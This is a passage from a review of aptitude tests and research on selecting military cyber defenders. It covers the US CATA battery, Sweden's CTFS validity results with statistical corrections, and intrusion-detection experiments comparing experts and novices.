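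The developers reported a validation study to the Air Force in 2017. According to Coovert and colleagues, the internal consistency of the tests ranged from 0.61 for a matrix reasoning test to 0.90 for one in which people control a changing system. If these two tests each had a true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly measured criterion, the expected observed correlations would be 0.39 and 0.47, so the less reliable test would be the weaker predictor.

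A military working group on recruitment policy reviewed the study and found several flaws that affect how to interpret its results. Coovert and colleagues do not specify the flaws. In early 2019 the Air Force was still examining a few of the tests, and the reviewers considered it unknown whether CATA could be used for selection. Three years later, Lif and colleagues compared CATA with other cyber batteries and found public evidence of predictive validity only for the ASVAB Cyber Test, and only for course scores. They also mention data that Campbell and Bradley presented in 2018, which partly support the idea that different cyber jobs need different abilities.

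The Electronic Data Processing Test suggests how much a battery without computer questions might add to the ASVAB. Coovert and colleagues report that among 113 trainees in cyber warfare operations, scores on this test correlated 0.44 with final grades, compared with 0.51 for the ASVAB's general composite. Adding the test to the composite raised the share of variation explained from 26% to 28%, after adjusting for the number of predictors. CATA's attention tasks may overlap less with the ASVAB than the older test's analogies and arithmetic problems do, so they could add more.

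### What Air Force specialists consider important

Coovert and colleagues also interviewed 11 specialists about the abilities and traits that separate the most successful cyber workers from average ones. Seven mentioned being a team player, and seven mentioned effort and a drive to achieve. None mentioned any of the five abilities that the model assigns to defenders: anomaly detection, vigilance, pattern recognition, speed of response and resistance to interference. Three did mention the ability to tell that something is wrong or about to go wrong, which is closely related to anomaly detection.

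Job documents gave the model more support. The documents for all six Air Force jobs in the review stated or implied a need for vigilance and anomaly detection, although none indicated a need for fast responses or resistance to interference from earlier information. Neither source is strong evidence about what predicts performance. Supervisors see effort and cooperation every day but can hardly observe how well a colleague resists such interference.

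The reviewers then had 45 Air Force cyber personnel rate 38 abilities and 24 traits and pick the most and least important. They concluded that existing military tests covered nine important characteristics poorly: four abilities (active learning, decision making, deductive reasoning and systems thinking) and five traits (analytical thinking, adaptability, dependability, persistence and situational awareness). They proposed measuring these with a computer game. CATA was the only military test they found for anomaly detection and vigilance, but they still counted both as possible gaps because its validation was unfinished.

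### The commercial version

In July 2021 Haystack Solutions, a start-up from the university, began selling CATA to companies. University of Maryland's *New Cybersecurity Aptitude Assessment Arises from Research* (2021) identifies Bunting as a university scientist, a co-inventor of the test and the company's chief technology officer. The company's press release, published as My TechDecisions' *U.S. DoD Identified Elite Cyber Talent With 95%+ Accuracy Using Haystack Solutions* (2021), contains much stronger claims than the Air Force review but too little detail to check them.

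The company says that CATA correctly classified 97% of the "elite" students on an Air Force course, meaning those with an average of at least 90%. This figure is the test's sensitivity, and it means little unless we also know how many other students the test labelled elite. If 30 of the 100 students on a course were elite, a test that picked 29 of them would have a sensitivity of 97%. But if it also picked 50 of the other 70, only 37% of the students it picked would be elite, compared with 30% if students were picked at random.

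A second claim is that CATA distinguished highly skilled from untrained Air Force cyber personnel with 84% accuracy. Telling two extremes apart is easier than selecting among applicants, most of whom fall somewhere in between. The skilled group had also been trained, and perhaps more strictly selected, so its members could differ from the untrained group for many reasons. To show that CATA predicts skill, researchers would have to test people before they become skilled.

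The release also describes groups of test-takers with different profiles. One group scored low on many tasks, but the company considered its members well suited to cyber roles because they did well on vigilance and two attitude scales. Low scorers may have strengths that their low scores don't reflect, but with so many scores, an analyst can find a favorable pattern for almost anyone. The pattern would have to be tested on a new group of people to learn whether it predicts anything.

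A full battery also takes a long time. EC-Council, a company known for security certificates, sells a product with the same five sections. In *Say Hello to the Future of Cybersecurity*, it credits the product's design to the Maryland centre's psychologists. According to EC-Council's *CyberQ Aptitude*, the 14 tests take about three hours, roughly ten times as long as the Cyber Test.

### Attention tests for controllers and flight crews

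The best argument for test batteries like CATA comes from other military trades. *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) tested 490 sailors and marines in training on attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal and ignore distractions. In one test, a circle marks a spot and the trainee watches it for 2 to 12 seconds. An asterisk then flickers in the centre of the screen as a distraction, and the trainee must identify a letter that appears at the marked spot for an eighth of a second.

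The researchers calculated how much of the variation in training results each predictor explained beyond what the others explained. They also calculated how likely each sample was to reveal a real gain of 5 percentage points.

| Trainees | Number | Unique share explained by attention control | Chance of detecting a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers | 119 | 9.1% of academic performance | 55% |
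| Naval flight officers | 78 | 11.8% of preflight course results, 4.3% of flight performance | 37% |
| Naval aviators | 293 | Small, not significant | 94% |

Among the controllers, the AFQT uniquely explained 5.2% of the variance in training performance, less than the attention tests. The Navy measured this performance by how often trainees had to repeat part of the course, whether they failed it, and whether they finished without a setback. Only 41% of controller students finished without a setback between 2014 and 2022, so a better test would be valuable. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an estimate that raising validity by 0.02 would prevent 15 failures per 1,000 controllers and save the Navy $1.5 million.

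Two features of the study favour the attention tests over the AFQT. The Navy had already selected its controllers on ASVAB scores, which weakens the AFQT's correlation more than that of a test not used for selection. Several tests combined also fit chance patterns more easily than a single score. On average, three tests with no predictive power would appear to explain about 2.5% of the variation among 119 people and about 4% among 78, which is close to the figure for the flight officers' performance in the air.

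The aviators are the largest group, so a moderate gain would have been easiest to detect among them. Attention control may therefore help in some jobs and add little in others, even when both involve watching several streams of information at once. Defenders resemble air traffic controllers in some ways, but these results do not show that CATA's different tasks will predict detection.

### Similar batteries in Britain and the US Army

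The British Ministry of Defence and IBM developed the Defence Cyber Aptitude Test on the same principle. *Searching for cyber aptitude from within the armed forces* (Keeley, Parkes and Pons, 2017) argues that technology changes too fast for a test of current knowledge, so selectors should assess underlying abilities and behaviour. Lif and colleagues describe a test that measures eight dimensions of personality or behaviour, such as conformity, and five cognitive abilities, such as spotting errors.

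*Innovative Cyber Talent Spotting in an Uncertain World* (Porteous, 2016) still listed the test's validation and commercialization as future steps. UKAuthority's *Collaboration with IBM aims to identify staff with aptitude* later reported that the ministry was introducing the test across the armed forces. Lif and colleagues found very little public information about the test's validity, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works better or worse than a general ability test.

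The US Army later built its own test of abilities common to many cyber jobs. Adis, Wind and colleagues (2022), in *Common Cyber Capabilities Assessment*, state that no existing test could identify potential in service members who lacked cyber knowledge. Candidates imagine working for a company that moves people through vacuum tubes. They learn how the system works and then solve problems with it, so the test measures learning directly. In a trial with 67 people, scores had small to medium correlations with general intelligence, so the test could add information that an intelligence test doesn't provide. The researchers have not yet compared the scores with performance in any cyber job or course.

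### A study that would test CATA on detection

Researchers could test the claim made for CATA by giving the battery to recruits before any cyber training and keeping the scores secret from instructors and supervisors. The armed forces would admit people across a wide range of CATA scores, and the researchers would also record AFQT scores and prior computer knowledge. After training, every participant would work through the same alerts, with enough planted attacks for a reliable score. The researchers would mainly assess how well each person separates attacks from harmless activity, using both sensitivity and precision. Part of the task should come at the end of a long, quiet shift, when vigilance ought to matter most.

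The researchers would need to fix the defender score in advance, using the core and the five abilities that the model links to defending. Suppose the AFQT alone correlates 0.30 with detection. If the CATA score explains another 2% of the variation in detection, the study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of confirming it. If the score explains another 5% instead of 2%, about 140 people would be enough. If the researchers estimated each test's weight from the data, they would have to check those weights in a second group.

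Even if the CATA improved clearly on the AFQT, the four-way model of jobs might still be wrong, because a longer set of reasoning tests might do just as well. The same participants should therefore complete a software development task. If the model is right, scores for anomaly detection and vigilance will mainly predict how well people detect attacks, while scores for creativity and mental models will mainly predict how well they develop software. To test the claim about hidden talent, the researchers would check whether, among recruits who started with almost no computer knowledge, those with high CATA scores later caught more attacks than those with low scores, without raising more false alarms.

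## Sweden's test for conscript cyber soldiers

In 2020 the Swedish Armed Forces chose their first conscript cyber soldiers partly with a new battery, the Cyber Test for Future Soldiers (CTFS). Half of it consists of questions about computers, as in the American Cyber Test, and half consists of cognitive tasks, as in CATA. The same conscripts took both halves before the same training, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Only 27 people completed the training, which limits what the comparison can show. Lif and colleagues, who developed the test at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, published the results in 2022.

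### From 100,000 conscripts to 27 graduates

Sweden sends a web form to nearly all of its 18-year-olds, and the conscription agency uses the answers to decide whom to call in for general tests. In 2020 these included I-prov 2000, a test of general cognitive ability with ten sections on non-verbal problems, language, spatial ability and technical understanding. Only people with excellent results went on to the CTFS.

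| Stage in 2020 | People | Information collected |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | about 100,000 | Health, schooling, personality, attitudes |
| General tests | about 15,000 | I-prov 2000, strength, endurance, sight, hearing, psychological assessment |
| Cyber tests | 62 | CTFS and a practical cyber test |
| Training | 30 | |
| Graduation | 27 | Course scores and a second CTFS |

The selectors considered the CTFS, the practical test and the earlier results together when they chose the 30. Lif and colleagues do not analyse the practical test, which was the part of the process closest to a work sample. They also have no course scores for the three conscripts who did not finish, so they cannot show whether low CTFS scores would have predicted who would not finish.

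### Two halves with different purposes

The CTFS is a three-hour written test. Its 36 knowledge questions cover computers in general (such as binary numbers), security, networks, operating systems, programming and web technology. The developers included these questions because knowledge gives a conscript a head start in fast-moving training and is an indirect sign of interest in computers. Their American counterparts had much the same reasons.

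The other half has 38 questions on reasoning, mathematics, error identification and analytical ability. The reasoning questions include working out rules from examples, and the analytical questions cover tendencies such as impulsive answering. Lif and colleagues designed this half to supplement the enlistment test, I-prov 2000. Its questions are harder and cover some abilities that I-prov 2000 does not measure separately.

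The greater difficulty matters because the candidates had such similar enlistment scores, and a harder test can reveal differences between people who score almost equally on I-prov 2000. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* explains that Nordic enlistment tests had to assess the vast majority of young men in each year group. I-prov 2000 uses a nine-point scale, on which scores normally have a standard deviation of about 2. According to Lif and colleagues, scores spread 2.25 times as widely among all conscripts as among the 27 graduates, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 for the graduates. Most of the graduates therefore scored within a point or so of each other.

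### Ability predicted course scores and knowledge did not

The researchers averaged each graduate's examination results across several courses and correlated these averages with the graduates' scores from before training. The graduates did some coursework in groups, so the results may not fully reflect individual performance. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the correlations and the sample size of 27.

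| Predictor | Correlation with course scores | 95% interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-prov 2000 | 0.22 | −0.17 to 0.55 | 5% |
| CTFS ability half | 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 37% |
| CTFS knowledge half | 0.12 | −0.27 to 0.48 | 1% |
| CTFS total | 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.75 | 27% |

The total score very probably has some predictive value for these courses, but the interval is so wide that the test could be anything from weak to excellent. The interval for knowledge includes both zero and 0.37, the average correlation that Trippe and colleagues found between the American Cyber Test and course grades before correcting for range restriction, so the Swedish result does not contradict the American one. Their corrected figure of 0.64 is not comparable because the Swedish figure is uncorrected.

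The gap between the two halves' correlations with course scores, 0.61 and 0.12, is moderate evidence that ability was the better predictor. If both halves predicted equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 to 5 times in 100. That estimate assumes the halves correlated with each other about as weakly among the graduates as among the candidates, where the figure was 0.18.

The test's total predicted course scores less well than the ability half alone, because the knowledge half was a poor predictor. Even with the best possible weights, the two halves together would have reached only 0.61, the same as ability alone.

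Adding the CTFS to the enlistment test still clearly improved prediction. Together they explained 27% of the variation in course scores, compared with 5% for I-prov 2000 alone. If the CTFS added nothing, a gain this large would occur by chance only about once in 100 studies of this size. The American Cyber Test produced a much smaller gain, which Lif and colleagues suggest is partly because the AFQT is a stronger predictor than I-prov 2000. A new test is likely to add less when the existing one already predicts well.

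It is less clear whether the ability half predicted well because of anything specific to cyber work. Its scores correlated 0.61 with the enlistment test, I-prov 2000, among the candidates and an estimated 0.80 among all conscripts, so the two tests measure much the same thing. The ability half may have predicted better only because it was hard enough to separate very able people. To find out, the researchers would have to give candidates an equally hard reasoning test unrelated to computing and compare how well the two predict.

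### Why knowledge may have looked weaker than it is

Lif and colleagues point out that the scores used to judge the test came from academic courses, where general intelligence matters a great deal. This probably favoured the ability half of the test. They think the knowledge half may better predict ratings by peers or superiors and performance in security exercises, but they had no such data, and secrecy around the cyber soldiers may prevent them from collecting any. Experiments in which people search for intrusions have found that knowledge helps.

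Earlier selection may also have narrowed the range of knowledge among candidates. *Från få till fler* (Ekman, Dannberg and Palmqvist, 2026), a study of why so few women enter the training, surveyed 11 of the officers who interview conscripts after the general tests and decide whom to send to the cyber tests. The officers gave most weight to a conscript's interest in the job, followed by knowledge of IT, technology and programming. The Defence Research Agency has also given them interview questions about prior knowledge. If the officers already worked this way in 2020, few candidates with little computer knowledge would have reached the CTFS, and the measured correlation between knowledge and course scores would understate the true one.

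Former cyber soldiers attach little importance to prior knowledge. Ekman and colleagues asked members of the alumni association to choose the five most important of 23 qualities, and just under 40% replied. Problem-solving, learning ability and curiosity ranked highest, and nobody chose prior knowledge of IT or of cybersecurity. Everyone who replied had passed a selection that tested knowledge, so they may underestimate how hard the courses would be for someone with none. Opinions about a job are also weaker evidence than performance in it.

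### How far the corrections move the results

Range restriction was severe in this study, and Lif and colleagues corrected for it with the formula for direct selection. For I-prov 2000, the observed correlation is 0.22 and the ratio of the standard deviations is 2.25:

R = (2.25 × 0.22) / √(1 + (2.25² − 1) × 0.22²) = 0.495 / 1.094 = 0.45

The correction raises the share of variation explained from 5% to 20%, but it does not reduce the sampling error. Applying the formula to the ends of the confidence interval gives corrected correlations from about −0.37 to 0.83. The data therefore do not show how well I-prov 2000 would predict course scores if every conscript took the training.

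The ratio for the CTFS is unknown because only the 62 candidates took the test, so Lif and colleagues tried three values: 1.00, which means no correction; 1.17, which is the ratio between the candidates' and the graduates' spread; and 2.25, which assumes that selection narrowed CTFS scores as much as it narrowed I-prov 2000 scores.

| Assumed ratio | Estimated validity of the CTFS total | 95% interval after correction | Variation explained |
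|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.75 | 27% |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 34% |
| 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 66% |

The estimated variation explained more than doubles from the first row to the last. The middle row describes the 62 candidates, since it corrects only for selection after they took the CTFS. It is the most relevant row for the armed forces because they use the CTFS to choose among such candidates. The last row describes a hypothetical course open to all young Swedes.

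A ratio of 2.25 is probably too high even for that purpose. Among the candidates, CTFS totals correlated 0.51 with I-prov 2000. I-prov scores spread 1.72 times as widely among all conscripts as among the candidates. If the selectors had chosen candidates by I-prov 2000 alone, CTFS totals would spread about 1.23 times as widely among all conscripts as among the candidates. Multiplying this by 1.17 gives a ratio of 1.44 and a validity of about 0.66. The true ratio could be higher, because the selectors also considered other things that may be related to CTFS scores.

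The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship, which is doubtful for the whole population because the CTFS is hard and many ordinary conscripts would be guessing. Each knowledge question has five options, so someone who guessed on all 36 would get about 7 right. Score differences near that level are mostly luck and would predict little.

One published figure must also be wrong. With the ratio of 2.25, Lif and colleagues report a validity of 0.81 for the CTFS alone but 0.74 for I-prov 2000 and the CTFS together. The best combination of two predictors cannot predict less well than one of them. The formula for two predictors gives about 0.83 with their inputs. It also reproduces their combined results of 0.53 and 0.58 for the lower ratios, so the error does not affect their more cautious conclusion that the CTFS raised the explained variation from 20% to 34%.

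### The second test after 15 months

The 27 graduates retook the test just before they finished, about 15 months after the first time. Their two total scores correlated at 0.60 (95% interval about 0.28 to 0.80), with correlations of 0.64 for knowledge and 0.57 for ability. The questions within each half had given much more consistent results on the first test, with internal consistency coefficients of 0.79 for knowledge and 0.86 for ability. People's ranking therefore changed considerably between the two tests, even though the test ranked them consistently on a given day.

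Changes in ranking are to be expected for knowledge, because the conscripts studied computers between the tests and those who began with little knowledge had the most to learn. The changes may mean that the training worked rather than that the test was unreliable.

The low reliability of the ability half is harder to justify. It was 0.57 (interval 0.24 to 0.78), while Lif and colleagues cite about 0.85 for intelligence tests that people aged 18 to 24 repeat after a year. Correcting for range restriction, using the observed ratio of 1.17, raises the 0.57 only to 0.63. The researchers think guessing and outside factors such as sleep probably affected many scores. The graduates may also have tried less hard the second time, when they already had their places.

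The correlation of 0.61 with course scores looks surprisingly high given the low reliability. If the ability half's true reliability is 0.57, error in the test alone would have reduced the observed correlation by about a quarter, so the underlying correlation would be at least 0.81, even in a group that had already passed severe selection. More likely, the true reliability is higher than 0.57 or the true validity is lower than 0.61. With only 27 people, chance could easily have shifted either figure that far.

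Scores on the separate parts are too unreliable to guide decisions about individuals. Five of the six knowledge parts had retest correlations between 0.21 and 0.39. The test has 36 questions, an average of six per part. Cutting a test with a consistency of 0.79 to a sixth of its length would reduce its consistency to about 0.39, so parts this short should produce roughly these low correlations even with no training between the two sittings. The test therefore can't reliably show that a conscript is strong on networks but weak on operating systems.

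### Spotting errors did not go with the other abilities

Finding a suspicious entry among thousands of harmless ones seems to be a core skill for defenders, and the experts whom the developers interviewed stressed it, especially for reading log files. In the CTFS version of this task, candidates see several pieces of text or code and pick out the one that differs.

| Part of the ability half | Correlation with error identification | Correlation with total ability score | Retest correlation |
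|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.14 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Analytical ability | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Error identification | – | 0.17 | 0.48 |

Scores on the error identification part had almost no relation to scores on the other parts. They correlated only 0.17 with the total score, even though the total includes them. Lif and colleagues blame questions of the wrong difficulty and suspect that the format may also fail to measure the ability to identify errors. They say it is unclear whether the task is poor or the ability matters little in cyber work.

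When candidates were retested after 15 months, their results on error identification were more stable than their results on reasoning or analytical ability. With 27 people the differences are uncertain, but error identification seems to measure something consistently, and something different from what the other three parts measure. A part that overlaps little with existing tests could still have high incremental validity. Lif and colleagues calculated validity only for the two halves and the total, so the value of error identification on its own is unknown.

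The task also differs considerably from the job. The candidate has all the pieces of code in view and only needs to compare them. A defender reading a log often faces an entry that looks normal and is suspicious only because that account never logs in at night. Careful comparison does not help a defender who doesn't know what is normal for the account. A better test might let candidates learn what is normal on a small network before they look for the exceptions. Academic course scores would still be a poor criterion for validating it, because courses seldom require students to search logs for hours.

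Several other questions also need work. Of the 74 questions, 54 correlated significantly with the score on their half of the test. The article's summary gives 69, which counts the questions that correlated significantly with the score on their smaller section of the test. Two ability questions could not distinguish between candidates because everyone answered them correctly.

### Changes since the first cohort

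Lif and colleagues planned to follow the conscripts tested in 2021 and 2022 and to develop a version of the test for future cyber officers. Ekman and colleagues describe how the selection process has changed since then, but give no new correlations with performance. The main public evidence on the test's validity therefore remains the results from the first cohort's 27 graduates. Results from 300 graduates, or five cohorts of 60, would narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.52 to between 0.43 and 0.60, and the one around 0.12 to between 0.01 and 0.23. Pooling the cohorts would be difficult, though, because the Defence Research Agency reviews the test every year and changes questions and answer options.

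The ability, knowledge and practical tests at first each counted for a third of the result, but ability now counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The first cohort's results support this change, at least for predicting course scores. If ability and knowledge scores have the same spread, weighting them equally would have given a correlation of about 0.48 with course scores, and giving ability double weight would have raised it to about 0.56.

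The selection before the cyber tests now influences who becomes a cyber soldier much more than the tests do. Nearly 6,000 conscripts a year meet the requirements, but interviewing officers send only about 100 of them to the tests, where they compete for about 60 places. Ekman and colleagues propose testing more people. If the tests correlate 0.50 with performance, choosing the best 60 of 100 candidates raises average performance by about 0.32 standard deviations over choosing at random. Choosing the best 60 of 600 would raise it by about 0.88, if the tests predicted equally well in the larger group.

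More testing would also help show whether the tests are fair to women. Women make up about 18% of those who meet the requirements but only 5% of those who take the cyber tests. In the three years to 2025, 8 of the 15 women who took them passed (53%), compared with about 60% of all candidates, but one more woman passing would have closed the gap. Men supply over 90% of the answers that the developers use to improve the questions, so Ekman and colleagues recommend trying the tests on a group with more women.

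The general enlistment test is also new. I-prov 2025 replaced the version from 2000 in May 2025, according to *Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of the conscription agency, Plikt- och prövningsverket. The first full year group to take it will fill training places in 2026 and 2027. The Swedish Defence University's *Follow-up of the Swedish Enlistment Battery (SEB)*, which calls the test SEB-2025, lists two subtests each for logical, verbal and visuospatial ability. The university plans to study the test's predictive validity between 2025 and 2029.

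The CTFS will need a new evaluation alongside this test, because the gain found in 2022 was over I-prov 2000. If the new test separates high scorers better than the old one did, the ability half of the CTFS will add less. The knowledge half would probably be less affected, since it correlated only 0.17 with I-prov 2000 and the new test, like the old one, has no section on computers.

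## Knowledge in intrusion detection experiments

The American Cyber Test predicted course grades moderately well, while knowledge of computers hardly predicted them among Sweden's first cyber conscripts. Neither result shows whether knowledge helps a defender notice an intruder. *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) tested this directly by asking people with and without a background in security to watch events on a small simulated network and look for attacks.

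### One display, two decisions

A real intrusion detection system compares network traffic and computer logs with a set of rules and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez built a simplified version that novices could use. It listed network events, each with a short description and any alert the system had raised.

*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes the procedure. Participants first answered a questionnaire about networks and information security, covering theory, practice and experience with intrusion detection systems. The researchers used the answers to establish each person's expertise. Participants then watched five scenarios of 20 events each, with a new event every 10 seconds. Four scenarios contained an attack: defacing a website, running a sniffer (a program that records passing network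 traffic), overloading a service until it stops responding, and stealing confidential data. The fifth contained no attack.

Participants judged whether single events were malicious, which resembles triage, and whether the whole sequence amounted to an attack, which is closer to the conclusion of an investigation.

People with security knowledge flagged more malicious events and fewer harmless ones than novices did. They also distinguished between types of attack, while novices did not. According to *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, however, knowledge contributed less to judgments about the whole sequence of events. *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification* (Lugo, Juozapavicius and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this last result as no significant difference between the groups.

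### Hit and false-alarm rates

Saeed (2024), in *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection*, used the 2015 questionnaire and a similar display. Saeed reports 75 participants: 35 students from Al Neelain University in Sudan, who served as novices, and 40 security professionals. Each scenario had 20 events, of which 7 were malicious. In one event, a file transfer program ran on the web server while traffic stayed at 3.3 megabits per second.

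| | Malicious events flagged (hits) | Harmless events flagged (false alarms) | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 55% | 15% | 66% | 1.16 |
| Novices | 44% | 18% | 57% | 0.76 |

The last two columns are calculated from Saeed's rates. The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory and describes how well someone separates two kinds of event, however readily they flag:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

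Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The experts did better than the novices but still missed 45% of the malicious events.

The difference in detection is small compared with the difference in knowledge. Saeed's test statistics imply that the experts' and novices' average scores differed by about three standard deviations on both theory and practice. For instance, every expert knew what a denial-of-service attack is, compared with 36% of the novices. Applicants for a defender's job differ much less in knowledge, and probably also in detection. The questionnaire can distinguish professionals from beginners, but its theory questions can hardly rank professionals, because most experts scored at or near the maximum on them.

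The experts' advantage also depended on the attack. They were clearly better at detecting events in the data theft scenario, and their lead in the sniffer scenario was just short of statistical significance. The groups did not differ significantly in the defacement and overload scenarios.

Precision would be far lower in most real queues. If only 1% of events were malicious, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 3.6% for experts and 2.4% for novices. These rates may also change with the mix of alerts. Roden gave 51 people a queue in which either 50% or 96% of the alerts were false. Sensitivity was about 90% with 50% false alerts and close to 100% with 96%, although precision was lower with 96%.

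### Problems with the 2024 comparison

Saeed's abstract and methods section describe the scenarios differently. According to the abstract, novices worked through ten scenarios with attacks such as phishing and malware, while experts worked through three complex ones with advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions) and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet fixed). The methods section describes both groups' scenarios as random and doesn't mention a difference in difficulty.

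If the abstract is right, the experts knew more than the novices but also worked on harder scenarios, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. For example, if novices would have caught only 35% of the malicious events in the experts' scenarios, the experts' real lead would be 20 percentage points instead of 11. The verdicts would be just as hard to interpret, because experts who only matched novices while working on harder scenarios would be the better judges.

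If the methods section is right, the scenarios were equally hard on average, but novices and experts were still tested differently. Novices had seven more scenarios, so they had more chance to practise or get tired. They also worked in a university computer room, while the experts took part online. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same scenarios under the same conditions.

The number of scenarios also affects the times. Experts finished in 25 minutes and novices in 60, which Saeed attributes to the experts' knowledge and experience. But the experts had far fewer scenarios, and the times include the questionnaire. If the questionnaire took 10 minutes, both groups spent 5 minutes on each scenario.

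The counts have a more serious problem. With 20 events per scenario, 35 novices who each saw ten scenarios would produce 7,000 judgments, and 40 experts who each saw three would produce 2,400. Saeed reports 11,000 and 1,200. Those totals would fit 55 novices and 20 experts, also 75 people in total. The completion times and scenario names in the results match those Roden gives for the 2015 experiment. Saeed does not explain any of this, so it is unclear whether the data are separate from the earlier experiment's, and the article should not count as an independent replication.

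Saeed's main test of the hit rates also treats every judgment as independent, although each person made dozens of them. One unusually careful expert influences 60 judgments, so the test makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is.

### From single events to a verdict

People who recognize malicious events better are not clearly better at recognizing an attack. This may seem odd, since one might expect the second skill to depend on the first. *Cognition and Technology* (Gonzalez, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer model of an analyst that works this way. The model compares each new event with similar ones in memory, classifies it as malicious or harmless, and declares an attack when the number of malicious events reaches a threshold, which represents the analyst's tolerance for risk.

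Suppose that people really decide this way, that they declare an attack after five flags, and that their judgments of single events are independent. Saeed's rates would then lead to these verdicts:

| | Attack declared when 7 of 20 events are malicious | Attack declared when all 20 are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% | 17% |
| Novices | 68% | 28% |

If people decided whether an attack had occurred simply by counting suspicious events, experts would therefore have an advantage in that decision too. One reason they may lose it is that they interpret the same number of suspicious events more cautiously. In Saeed's analysis, novices who had correctly detected only a few malicious events were more likely than experts to declare an attack. Saeed suggests that experts think such events could indicate either a breach or legitimate maintenance of the web server.

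Security knowledge alone is often not enough to tell whether unusual network activity is an attack. Gonzalez and colleagues note that maintenance, new sub-networks and changes in services or users can look like one. A sudden rise in traffic at a retailer could mean an attack, an approaching holiday or a sale. A defender who works there may know that a sale started that morning. Knowledge of a particular network and what is normal on it is called situated knowledge. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that defenders need it to make accurate decisions.

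The similar verdicts also have simpler explanations. Saeed mentions that novices benefited from being able to wait for telltale events near the end of a scenario before deciding. Real defenders need to stop an attack before it reaches that point. Each scenario also produces 20 event judgments but only one verdict, so the verdicts are a much less precise measure. Saeed's event counts correspond to 60 expert verdicts and 550 novice verdicts. With those numbers, a study would miss a true difference between 80% and 70% accuracy more than half the time.

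Ben-Asher and Gonzalez compared people with and without security knowledge on a simulated network that was new to all of them, so their experiment could not measure the effect of knowing the specific network (situated knowledge). Later papers sometimes describe this effect as a measured result. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), for example, reports that knowledge of the specific network affected the accuracy of decisions more than general expertise did. Researchers could measure the effect of situated knowledge by letting half of the experts and half of the novices study the network's normal traffic before the attacks begin.

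### How analysts learn a network

Fieldwork gives better evidence that working analysts rely on situated knowledge. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009), in *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, distinguish domain expertise, which covers networking and security in general, from situated expertise, which is specific to the analyst's own changing environment. A course can teach much of the domain expertise that intrusion detection requires, but analysts also need situated expertise, which they acquire by working with a particular network.

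A companion paper by the same researchers, *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (2009), describes their methods. They interviewed 11 people who worked with intrusion detection, at their workplaces where possible, and held two group discussions with six analysts each. They also followed a mailing list for a year and checked their findings in a survey of 54 analysts. The work was very similar across organizations that ranged from open university networks to defence contractors and financial companies.

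The paper illustrates this work with a composite analyst called Marcus, who arrives to find 38 alerts from the previous night. He immediately discards alerts about web server attacks on a machine he knows has no web server, and about a Windows attack on a machine that runs Linux. Another alert concerns the company's mail server. Marcus helped set it up and remembers blocking some of its ports, but he realizes that the attacked port has to stay open for colleagues who are travelling. He looks up the attack online, learns that a patch exists, and finds that nobody has installed it on this server.

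Marcus needs general knowledge to understand the attack and local knowledge to decide whether it matters to his organization. Some local knowledge is easy to pass on. For example, a list of machines and their software would let a newcomer discard the same irrelevant alerts. It is harder to explain what normal activity looks like. Roden describes this knowledge as implicit and hard to put into words, and says experts often acquire it by repeatedly adjusting the detection system to suit the organization without disrupting legitimate users. Roden also cites interviews with 41 analysts in which building site-specific knowledge emerged as one of four main challenges of the job.

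Many of the people Goodall and colleagues interviewed were mainly network or system administrators who did intrusion detection as part of their job. This can be an advantage, because someone who installs and configures servers learns what to expect from them. Counting years spent in security would miss this experience, so an administrator with two years on a network may understand its alerts better than a specialist with ten years elsewhere.

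The fieldwork shows what knowledge analysts use and how they learn it, but it did not measure how many attacks they caught. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, measured what a person adds to an intrusion detection system by comparing the system's alarms with those that remained after a single system administrator had filtered them. The system raised the alarms over four days, while attackers targeted five computer networks.

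The administrator significantly raised the share of alarms that corresponded to real attacks, and the probability of detecting an attack did not fall significantly. Filtering could not have raised that probability, because a person who only removes alarms cannot find an attack that the system missed. The lack of a significant drop does not rule out a small one.

The experiment included only one administrator, so it also cannot show how much administrators differ. Sommestad and Hunstad interviewed the administrator and analysed which kinds of expertise the work involved, but comparing the alarms doesn't show how much of the improvement came from general knowledge and how much from knowing the networks. Separating the two would require administrators who knew the networks and equally experienced outsiders to filter the same alarms.

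### Defenders on unfamiliar networks

Security expertise still helps on an unfamiliar network. Lugo and colleagues gave 49 participants in a military cyber exercise in Lithuania a questionnaire about an attack on a fictitious company. Participants looked through logs and screenshots, decided how far to pursue the problem, and could finish by sending a report to the head of security. The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 3 for identifying the attackers' goals, the weaknesses they used and the traces they left.

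Experts scored 0.68 points higher than novices, a large difference given that the average score across all participants was also 0.68. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.043), so its true size is uncertain. Experts also wrote longer reports, and report length correlated 0.73 with score, so length may explain part of their lead. Education level made no significant difference to scores.

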